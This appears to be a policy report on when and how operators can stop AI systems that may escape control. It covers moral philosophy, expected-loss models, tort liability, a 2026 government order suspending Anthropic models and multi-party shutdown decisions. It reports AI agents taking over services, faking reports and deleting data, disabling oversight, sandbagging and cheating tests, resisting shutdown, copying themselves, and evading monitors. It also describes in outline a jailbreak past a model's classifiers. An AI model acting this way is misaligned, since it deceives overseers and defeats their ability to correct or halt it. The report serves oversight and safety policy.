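In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley (2024) describes two arguments for the principle that "ought" implies "can". One comes from R. M. Hare, who imagined a gale driving him onto the French shore. He could not sensibly deliberate about whether to land in France, and he thought this also ruled out asking whether he ought to. The other argument is that inability excuses a person from acting. In David Copp's example, Aurelia sees a man drowning, but sharks would attack her before she could save him. Most people would say she has no duty to rescue him.

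In the best-known counterexample, a student promises to hand in a paper by 9 am but goes to the cinema instead of writing it. At 8:57 he tells his professor that he no longer has to hand it in, because he can't. Few people would accept this excuse. If inability always cancelled a duty, anyone could escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it, and a developer could escape the duty to stop a system by publishing its weights.

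Bradley answers that "ought" means different things in different conversations. When people are deciding what to do, ought implies can, so there is no point in advising the student at 8:57 to hand in a paper. When people are assigning blame, inability excuses only those who are not to blame for it. The student who went to the cinema has no excuse, but one who spent the last month in a coma does. People also use "ought" to describe an ideal, as when they say that teachers ought to explain things clearly, which can be true even of a teacher who can't.

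Suppose an AI company publishes a model's weights, and a copy on a stranger's machine later starts altering a hospital's prescriptions. The company cannot stop the copy. On Bradley's account, advising its engineers to stop it would be useless, and they should work out what else would protect the patients. The hospital can still blame the company for failing to stop the copy, provided the company was to blame for losing the ability to do so.

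We can reach a similar result by attaching dates to the duty and the ability, a distinction that *The Culpable Inability Problem for Synchronic and Diachronic 'Ought Implies Can'* (King 2019) emphasises. On Monday, the company could still ensure that it would be able to halt its model on Friday. It therefore had a duty it could carry out, and it broke that duty when it published the weights. The two approaches differ about what the company did wrong. If the dated duty is the only one, the wrong was complete on Monday and would have been the same if no copy had ever misbehaved. Bradley's account also allows the hospital to blame the company for Friday's failure.

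Psychologists and philosophers have tested how people use "ought". *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* reports three experiments. In the first, most participants said that someone who could not keep a promise still ought to keep it, but only if he was to blame for being unable to. Buckwalter and Turri, in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, ran eight experiments and found that people attributed duties to those who could not perform them, whatever the kind of inability and however long it lasted. The results conflict on whether the duty remains only when the person is to blame, perhaps because some participants were describing an ideal while others were assigning blame. In both papers, participants did not treat inability as automatically ending a duty, though a survey cannot show that they are right.

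An AI company that cannot reach a copy of its model may still be able to get it halted, for example by asking the cloud operator to suspend the machine it runs on. *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas 2024) describes an accountant who must make sure that her firm's tax return is submitted by 5 pm, either by sending it herself or by having her assistant send it. At 4:55 the firm's network crashes, and she has no way left to get it submitted. The company is in her position only when every way of getting the model halted has failed, and even then its case differs from hers if it caused the failure.

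### The last moment when a stop was possible

Bradley explains the student's guilt with the principle that if an action foreseeably makes someone unable to do something, and that inability foreseeably leads to a bad result, the person is responsible for both. To apply this to an AI system, we find the last moment when somebody could have prevented the harm and ask what they could have foreseen then.

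For an open-weight model, the last safe moment is usually the release of the weights. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, it may be deployment, when the model first gets accounts and tools that let it affect outside systems. It can also come earlier. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it came when OpenAI started the internal test or restarted it on 7 July. If a system might escape during training, the last safe moment is before training begins.

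*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that there is always a human decision of this kind. Writers on autonomous weapons have worried for two decades about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly take the blame for what a machine does because nobody could control or foresee it. The paper replies that a commander who activates such a weapon could have chosen not to, and then nothing would have happened.

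This reply shows that someone had control, but not that they knew enough to deserve blame. A technician who launches a routine test also presses a start button, and may not know that a manager has switched off the safeguards. Most of the blame should then go to whoever approved the test with the safeguards off. Philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible for effects they did not foresee but should have. American negligence law generally holds them responsible. Given the published experiments on shutdown resistance, a developer would find it hard to argue that loss of control was unforeseeable.

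People can also lose control of a system gradually, without any single decision to give it up. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz imagine a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road. The car slows down when it recognises pedestrians waiting at junctions, so it learns to arrive sooner by not recognising them. By the time a passenger sees a reason to press the emergency button, the car may already be speeding towards someone. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that a shutdown button should be only a backup, and propose continually testing the system's decisions in a simulated world, using tests that the system cannot detect. Such tests would help an operator act in time, but they may be difficult to build, because current AI models sometimes recognise when people are testing them.

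### Stopping now or waiting

Acting before control is lost usually means acting on weaker evidence. A simple model, devised for this report, illustrates when that is worthwhile. In the model, an operator whose system may be dangerously misaligned can stop it now, or let it run and stop it later if a fault appears.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that the system is dangerously misaligned |
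| *C* | The cost of a stop, mainly the value of the service it ends |
| *D* | The damage a misaligned system does before a successful later stop |
| *H* | The loss if nobody ever stops a misaligned system |
| *r*₀ | The chance that a stop works now |
| *r* | The chance that a stop works later, including the chance of noticing the fault in time |

Assume that an operator who waits may miss a fault but never stops a safe system by mistake. Assume also that the operator gets only one attempt to stop the system, and that if the system is misaligned, the operator eventually loses its service whether or not anyone manages to stop it.

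If the operator stops the system now, the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*₀)*H*. If the operator waits, it is *p*[*C* + *rD* + (1 − *r*)*H*]. Stopping now therefore has the lower expected loss when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *rD* + (*r*₀ − *r*)*H*),

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. The table gives the threshold for *p* when *C* and *D* are both 1 and *H* is 1,000.

| Chance a stop works now | Chance a stop works later | Stop now if *p* exceeds |
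|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 99% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 90% | 0.98% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |

Suppose a shutdown is certain to work both now and later. Stopping a safe system wastes 1 and letting a misaligned one run does 1 of extra damage, so the operator should stop the system only if it is more likely than not to be misaligned. If the chance of a successful shutdown will fall by just one percentage point, waiting adds a 1% chance of losing 1,000 if the system is misaligned. That is an average loss of 10, which lowers the threshold for stopping to an 8.3% chance of misalignment. If the chance of a successful shutdown will fall to 90%, the threshold drops to about 1%.

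In the last row, an operator whose shutdown attempts fail half the time needs stronger evidence to act early than one with perfect control. The chance of losing 1,000 is the same whether the operator acts now or later, so it cancels out. An early stop therefore saves only the smaller damage, *D*, in the half of cases where a later stop would have worked. Declining control makes early action urgent more than poor control does.

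This does not make it acceptable to run a system that people can stop only half the time. Before launch, the operator can prevent the harm with certainty by not launching, so *r*₀ is 100%. If *r* will be 50% once the system is running, the threshold for holding back the launch is about 0.2%. The operator in the last row has already passed the point when a small suspicion would have been enough reason not to launch, which is why people so often blame the decision to deploy or release.

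The same calculation can favour delay. If a stop has a 90% chance of working now and a 91% chance next month, waiting has the lower expected loss even if the system is certainly misaligned. An operator who wants to keep a profitable system running therefore has a motive to predict that control will improve slightly. The operator needs evidence for that prediction at least as good as the evidence of danger, such as a new shutdown mechanism that has already worked in a trial.

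When OpenAI's staff assessed the June alarm, they judged whether the activity was dangerous. Asking whether they could still stop the agents two weeks later would have been just as useful.

The precautionary principle in environmental law is a related idea. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) explain in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that, under this principle, nobody should postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty if delay may have irreversible consequences. They apply it to the duties of states, but the reasoning also fits a single operator. In the calculation, the cost of the measure matters too. If *C* were 100 instead of 1, the threshold in the third row would rise from 0.98% to about 50%.

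### Attempts that make things worse

A failed attempt to stop a system may provoke extra harm. Call this harm *B*, and suppose that it follows every failed attempt. If the system is certainly misaligned and the alternative is never to try, an attempt is worth making only when *r*₀*H* is greater than (1 − *r*₀)*B*. With a 10% chance of success and *H* still at 1,000, an attempt prevents an average harm of 100 and adds an average harm of 0.9 × *B*, so it does more harm than good once *B* exceeds about 111. With a 50% chance of success, that threshold rises to 1,000.

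A low chance of success therefore does not by itself rule out an attempt. If failure would add only 50, the attempt with a 10% chance of success is still clearly worthwhile, because on average it saves 100 and adds 45.

Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a process plant, such as a refinery, can cause the release of dangerous material that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut these plants down in a fixed order. Halting an AI agent halfway through changing a hospital's prescriptions could similarly leave some patients with two conflicting doses on file, so it might be safer to let the agent finish the record it was working on.

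With AI systems, a failed shutdown can also make the next attempt harder. Perez cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that repeated interruptions can teach a system trained on rewards to avoid them or to seek them out, depending on how it learns. An agent that loses one password may use others it has collected. If a cloud operator suspends one machine without telling the developer, copies elsewhere may keep running, and the developer may lose the chance to halt them all at once. The duty to act can then become a duty to prepare, by finding the copies and agreeing with the other parties on when to shut them down. But preparation takes time, so it is a poor choice if control is declining quickly.

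The calculation also leaves out milder measures and repeated attempts. Operators can often narrow a system's permissions or pause it for a day, which makes *C* much smaller and early action easier to justify, and they can try again after a failed stop. The figures add everybody's losses together, regardless of whether the operator, its customers or strangers bear them, and whether the operator created the danger. Nobody knows *p* or *r* precisely, and the threshold is very sensitive to *r*, as the difference between the second and third rows shows. An enormous *H* would also make tiny probabilities decisive, which is the problem of fanaticism again. The calculation is therefore better for comparing situations than for deciding when to switch off a particular system.

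### Negligence and the burden of a precaution

American judges sometimes use a similar calculation to decide whether someone has been negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A barge carrying flour had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sunk. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called nearby boats in time for them to pump out the water. Hand held that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

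The case fits AI systems well because the barge sank when nobody was there to notice the problem while others could still help. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is misaligned, and a monitoring tool would keep the chance that a later shutdown succeeds at 100% instead of letting it fall to 90%. With *H* at 1,000, the tool is worth about 1. A developer that failed to install it when it could have done so for half that amount would be negligent on Hand's reasoning, even though the system was 99% likely to be safe.

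Lawfare explains that a plaintiff must show it is more likely than not that the developer owed a duty, broke it and caused the injury. The plaintiff does not have to show that disaster was likely when the developer made its decision. A 1% risk can be enough to make a decision careless, provided the plaintiff can prove what the developer did and what harm resulted.

Courts also look at what other companies do, and generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to another Lawfare article. This may not help plaintiffs much yet. Perez found that none of the safety frameworks published by leading AI developers provides for halting a model that is already running. But a developer could not rely entirely on what its rivals do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tug owner liable for losing two barges in a storm because the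 tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few other tugs carried radios for that purpose. Hand wrote that an entire industry may lag in adopting new safety devices.

A more serious difficulty is that negligence law tends to concern how someone does something, not whether they should do it at all. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares a developer to a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. By the same reasoning, a court would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a powerful AI system that nobody fully understands, even though that may have been the last decision that could have prevented the harm.

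Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more optimistic about negligence, though most legal scholars who have written about AI prefer other rules. He argues that negligence better accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to people other than the developer. In a summary for The ALI Adviser, he adds that only negligence is broad enough to cover all the important ways developers can cause serious harm, including internal use, poor security for model weights and open release. For example, a court could find that publishing a model's weights was careless without deciding whether anyone should have trained it. This would answer part of Noema's objection, because developers often give up control when they release a model.

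Ramakrishnan also proposes two changes to the law. Developers would have to pay for some purely financial or emotional injuries if their model did something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as theft or deceit. And a plaintiff injured in this way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The second change would help victims of a system that nobody could stop, since the evidence of what went wrong is often on the developer's servers.

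### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris in unexpected directions even when the crew is careful. An activity is abnormally dangerous under the Restatement (Third) of Torts if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

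An AI system that its developer cannot reliably stop arguably meets the first requirement, since care after launch does not remove the risk. The second depends on how broadly a court describes the activity, because hundreds of millions of people use AI models but only a handful of companies train the most powerful ones. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that courts could treat training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" as abnormally dangerous, if they become convinced of the danger. This would extend the law significantly, because courts have not traditionally treated writing software as comparable to blasting.

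The strongest reason for the extension is that strict liability makes a developer consider whether to launch at all, as well as how carefully to do it, because the developer must pay for any resulting harm. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues on similar grounds that liability directly addresses the main policy problem of advanced AI. Weil was replying to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

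*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that strict liability presupposes someone who creates a source of danger and can control it. If an AI system is dangerous precisely because nobody can control it, this justification seems to fail. As with "ought implies can", one can reply that the control that matters came earlier. A blasting company cannot control debris in the air, but it could have decided not to light the fuse. Similarly, a developer that could have kept its weights private had control when it mattered. This reply works less well against a cloud operator that never chose to launch the system.

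Liability also cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer's assets and insurance would cover only 10 of the 1,000 lost in a catastrophe. If the chance of a successful stop will fall from 100% to 90%, the threshold that protects everyone is still 0.98%. But the threshold that protects the developer's own finances is about 34%, so the developer has a financial reason to let a system run when the evidence justifies stopping it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines Weil's remedy, which combines strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and uses punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

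*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes modeling AI liability on nuclear power, making it strict, capped and exclusive to the developer. The cap would make the risk insurable. The paper defends it against the objection that it encourages carelessness by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover. Exclusive liability has a drawback when a shutdown may fail, because deployers and cloud operators would owe victims nothing and so would have less financial reason to help with a shutdown that needs their cooperation.

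The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July that would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable. Victims could sue within six years of discovering their injury, and a developer could not use contracts to make others cover its losses. Existing claims, including negligence, would remain available, so a deployer that carelessly ignored a warning could also be liable. The bill is a draft for legislators and has no legal force.

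Some writers would go beyond compensation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses making it a crime for a developer to create AI agents that cause systemic risks to society, whether or not the developer was careless. It compares an agent that escapes its developer to chemicals leaking from a factory into a river, for which British law already imposes strict liability. The paper acknowledges the counter-argument that researchers are already trying to make models safe. If nobody yet knows how to prevent every escape, the threat of punishment can only deter developers from running the riskiest systems, which may be what supporters of the offence want.

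Compensation is no use if the harm is large enough. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that someone who creates an ordinary extreme hazard does so at their own peril, because they will have to compensate the victims. A catastrophic and irreversible risk is "at everyone's peril", so the law has to restrict it beforehand.

Ramakrishnan also objects that the prospect of being sued, whether under negligence or strict liability, discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, because their findings can become evidence against them. A developer that investigates less is less likely to notice a fault in time, so *r* falls. Liability could then give a developer a stronger reason to stop a dangerous system early while leaving it with less of the knowledge it needs to do so. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation in which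 the government or independent experts check how developers handle these risks.

### Duties that remain when no stop is possible

Even when nobody can stop a system, the people responsible for it still have to do what they can to reduce the harm. Perez compares this with climate policy, in which governments try to reduce the risk at its source and prepare for the harm that comes anyway. The legal duty that comes from creating a physical danger also continues, so a developer that can no longer halt its system may still have to warn the people at risk.

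The developer should warn those who can act on the warning and tell them what to do. If copies of a model are altering prescriptions, hospitals need to know which software flaw the copies exploit, which passwords they hold and how to recognise their activity in a log. A general announcement that a model has behaved unexpectedly would not help them much. It is often better to tell the threatened organisations privately first, because too much public detail can help criminals exploit the same flaw, and an agent with internet access might read the warning. But the developer should not wait until it has worked out exactly what happened. In early July, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service, and a prompt warning about their methods might have helped other companies find the same weaknesses in their own systems.

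Containing a system means reducing what it can reach while it continues to run. The hospital can change its passwords, repair the flaw and issue prescriptions on paper for a few days. A cloud operator can block traffic from machines it does not control, and a hosting platform can remove the weights so that fewer people make new copies. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to do any of this itself, so it mainly helps by giving others the information and tools they need. Like a failed shutdown, containment can cause extra harm, for instance by cutting a connection that a patient's treatment depends on.

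Developers should preserve evidence even when deleting everything seems like the responsible choice. The logs may show where copies of the system went, and researchers can use a securely stored copy of the weights to study how the other copies are likely to behave and test defences against them. However, someone might steal or restart the stored weights. OpenAI addressed this risk in July by encrypting its research model and closing it to researchers. American courts can also penalise a company for destroying relevant evidence when it should expect a lawsuit.

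People the system has already harmed may need direct help. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone whose conduct has left another person physically injured and helpless must take reasonable care to prevent further injury, even if the conduct was innocent. This legal duty would cover a patient who got the wrong drug from an AI system, but not a company that lost its data. The moral duty is wider, and strongest for a developer that gave up control when it could have kept it. Such a developer might lend engineers to the hospital, pay for the extra staff that paper prescriptions require, and compensate patients without making each of them sue. A cloud operator that had no warning owes less, though it may be the only party that can tell investigators who rented the machines.

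## Who may order a stop, on what evidence, and at what cost

Even when a stop would work, someone has to order it, and they may decide wrongly or have no right to decide. Perez lists four questions the law should answer for any dangerous technology. What can people interrupt, and with what side effects? Who may do it, and over whose objection? What evidence is enough? Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the evidence? He compares the answers for agentic AI with those for three older technologies.

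| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in stages | One train, with effects on others | Parts of the system, at several sites |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
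| What evidence is enough? | A visible danger | Limits that standards and licences set in advance | Signs that rule books list for each role | Mostly whatever the firm decides |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Experts' and officials' | Passengers' and staff's | Unsettled, since each party knows only part |

Answering one of these questions well is little use if the others go unanswered. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child, who can see the danger but has no account on the system and no means of stopping the oven. Even answering every question does not guarantee a stop. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches, although they have the means, the authority and a clear instruction to do so.

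### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and keep the model from answering them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive computer security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

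At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

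The Commerce Department did not publish the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) relies on David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, for the government's reasons. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the result as a working cyber weapon.

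Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the grounds for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a fair statutory process based on technical facts.

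After the order, Anthropic ran tests that supported its main technical point. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker, who could have used another model. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check its side of the argument.

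The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Perez points out that this restart was gradual and depended on evidence, while most rules on stopping AI systems barely cover restarting them.

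The government was worried about people misusing the models, not about misalignment, but the case still raised all four of Perez's questions. Anthropic could halt the models for everyone but not for just the group the order named. The two sides disagreed about how much evidence should be enough to suspend a service with hundreds of millions of users, and about whose judgment should prevail. The finding came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

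### Powers without clear limits

Rozenshtein thinks the order probably rested on export control law. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation, and it had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

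A narrower order might have been worse. Export law applies most easily to the model's weights, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. An order controlling only the weights would therefore have left ordinary users unaffected while barring employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from accessing them. Rozenshtein notes that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

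The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that the government acted for political reasons, but it had published no standard for such orders, so outsiders couldn't tell whether this one was a safety decision or a punishment. The government can also delay a model without issuing an order. Perez notes that OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer, under protest, because officials asked it to.

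Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raise the same objection to the kill switches that lawmakers now want. They call it "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. These match three of Perez's questions, and the June order left all three open to dispute. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also sees the order as a reason for Congress to settle who holds the power.

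The case for a loosely defined power is that nobody can list every danger in advance, and that a government may need to act before it can publish its evidence. Older safety laws show that a power can be both quick and limited. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts at most sixty days. A similar rule for AI would have let the Commerce Department act that same Friday evening, but the department would have had to justify itself to a judge to keep the models offline beyond that limit.

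### Evidence that firms judge and systems can distort

In a chemical plant, technical standards and operating licences set the limits at which operators must shut down. An AI developer mostly sets its own shutdown triggers and decides whether an event has met them. It knows its system better than anyone else, but it also loses money and test results when it stops the system. OpenAI's staff may have judged the alarm of 27 June in good faith, but no outside rule specified how to respond to such an alarm, and no outsider reviewed their decision.

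Anthropic has proposed a common scale for one kind of evidence, jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores each technique on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

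By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the scores, so two honest assessors could still reach opposite conclusions. The proposal also covers only what people can make a model do, so an agent that leaves its test environment unprompted would need a different scale.

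An AI system can also distort the evidence against it. Perez describes an experiment in which AI agents that managed money and faced dismissal faked their profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it when researchers confronted them. In other experiments, models tried to disable their oversight and kept up the deception in their answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions. Models can fail tests on purpose to hide what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat, and that none reliably admitted it.

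Clean logs are weaker evidence that an agent is safe if the agent can edit them. Suppose a safe agent always leaves clean logs, and an operator who thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous finds nothing suspicious in its logs. If a dangerous agent would leave clean logs only 10% of the time, the operator can lower the estimate to about 1%. If the agent can edit its logs, and a dangerous one would leave them clean 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 8%. Operators therefore need records that the agent cannot change.

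Some harmful behaviour develops through small steps, none of which would justify a stop on its own. In a study that Perez cites, a simple monitor that looked at the pattern of an agent's actions caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. A human overseer is less likely to notice such a pattern, because people lose concentration when they rarely have to intervene and tend to trust a machine even when it is wrong. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the policies rely on checks that people cannot perform.

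OpenAI responded to the July intrusion by moving to automate more of the decision to stop a system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor watching its other systems. An automatic stop makes sense when a person would be too slow, for instance when a trading agent can sell an owner's investments before the owner has read the first confirmation. But a monitor that relies on the reasoning models write out as they work may miss a danger that never appears there, and researchers warn that this source of evidence may not last. OpenAI also still decides which issues count as severe.

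### Lost services and dangerous shutdowns

Making a stop easier also makes a wrongful stop more likely. An escalator's emergency button halts the steps at once and can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator and strangled a rider. London's transport authority tries to discourage misuse with a fine, but it can be impossible to find out who pressed a button that anyone could reach.

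When an AI system is stopped, the most common loss is the service itself. The June order cut off hundreds of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. It also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to defend computer systems, and the first to regain access waited two weeks. An order meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may therefore have increased it for a while. Perez finds that laws on stopping AI systems generally do not settle who is liable for a wrongful stop, so customers may have to bear losses they could not have prevented.

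Customers can reduce those losses by preparing for a stop. TechTarget advises companies to consider shutdown in their contracts with AI suppliers and in their own plans, even before the law requires it. For example, a hospital that can still issue prescriptions on paper can more easily switch off a dangerous AI agent.

A sudden stop can be dangerous. In a chemical plant, for example, material may be under pressure, very hot or partway through a reaction, so engineers design the shutdown as a sequence. Operators respond to an alarm first. If a measurement crosses a set limit, an automatic system closes valves in a fixed order to bring the plant to a safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Even when an American court halts work because of imminent danger, the law lets the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown stay on site.

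An AI agent needs to be shut down in steps too, because it may leave scheduled tasks and half-finished instructions behind. Staff might stop the agent that manages prescriptions from taking new work, let it finish or undo its changes to the current record, cancel its scheduled tasks, revoke its credentials and then switch it off. This is sensible if the agent is only faulty. If it is resisting, delay gives it time to copy itself or use another password, so staff may have to cut it off at once and accept some damaged records. Safety standards for machinery similarly distinguish between removing power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first.

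A shutdown mechanism can become a target. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators found it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that compulsory kill switches would be worse than the danger they address. This is more plausible for a switch that could halt the software behind many hospitals or power stations at once, because an attacker who controlled it could do all of that damage in one step. It is hard to believe of a switch whose misuse would interrupt a chatbot for an afternoon.

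### When any one of several parties can act

Giving several parties the power to stop a system protects against one of them failing to act, but it also creates a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, only one of them has to think it is a good idea for it to happen. The person most likely to be mistaken then decides for everyone, and the action happens too often.

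Suppose five parties can each halt the agent that manages prescriptions: its developer, its deployer, the cloud operator, a hosting platform and a security firm. Each has a 10% chance of judging a safe agent dangerous and a 60% chance of recognizing a dangerous one. Assume they judge independently.

| Number who must agree | Chance of stopping a safe agent | Chance of stopping a dangerous agent |
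|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 99% |
| Two | 8% | 91% |
| Three | 0.9% | 68% |
| All five | 0.001% | 8% |

If any one party can order a stop, the group will wrongly stop a safe agent 41% of the time, even though each party judges a safe agent correctly nine times in ten. Requiring two parties to agree cuts this to 8% and still catches most dangerous agents. The last row shows the opposite problem, which Bostrom and his co-authors also recognised. When every party must cooperate, any one of them can prevent the stop. Agentic systems can have this problem too, since a clean stop may need both the developer and the deployer.

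How many parties should have to agree to a stop depends on the stakes. If failing to stop a dangerous agent is ten times as bad as stopping a safe one, letting any one party order a stop is better than requiring two to agree only when the agent is at least 30% likely to be dangerous. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. These figures assume that the five parties judge independently. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, requiring three of them to agree gives no protection against that mistake.

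Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position talk to one another, follow a shared decision procedure, or at least allow for the possibility that they are the one who is mistaken. Suppose the cloud operator starts with a 10% suspicion of the agent and then sees what looks like an attack. On the figures above, its suspicion should rise to 40%. If it then learns that the other four examined the agent and saw no danger, its suspicion should drop to about 2.5%. If the other four have not examined the agent, its suspicion should stay at 40%. The operator should therefore find out what the others know before it treats their inaction as disagreement.

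Patients may receive the wrong drugs while someone waits for an answer. One way to reduce this risk is to let any party impose a short pause but require a second party to agree before a full stop. If a ten-minute pause does a hundredth of the harm of a full stop, a 41% chance of a needless pause does less harm on average than a 0.9% chance of a needless full stop. This arrangement works only if the system can pause safely and a system that resists being stopped cannot use the pause as a warning.

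Another reply is that a party with evidence nobody else has should be more willing to act alone when delay would be fatal. The curse gives that party reason to doubt its judgment, but waiting can still be dangerous. In Perez's incident data, nothing stopped the system about 80% of the time, which suggests that inaction has been the more common mistake so far. That could change if many more parties gain the power to stop one another's systems.

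### AI systems acting against other AI systems

An AI system may be the first to notice that another is misbehaving. Anthropic publishes a constitution to guide its Claude models. The constitution tells Claude to report unsafe behaviour by other AI systems, including copies of itself, to the people responsible, even if they have not asked. It also tells Claude not to help other systems behave unsafely, and to avoid drastic action on its own. If Claude has doubts, it should raise them or decline to continue.

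Suppose a hospital uses Claude to review software, and Claude finds another agent copying patients' records to an outside server. Under this guidance, Claude should tell the hospital's staff but not break into the other agent's server or delete its files. Anthropic's reasons for caution resemble the problems of evidence above. A model may see only part of a situation and be unable to check what it sees, and someone may be deceiving it to provoke an intervention. The apparent theft could be a backup the hospital ordered.

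The unilateralist's curse is also worse for AI systems, because one model may run in thousands of copies. If 2,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly attacking a harmless system, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will. Copies may also share a flaw, in which case hundreds could make the same mistake at once.

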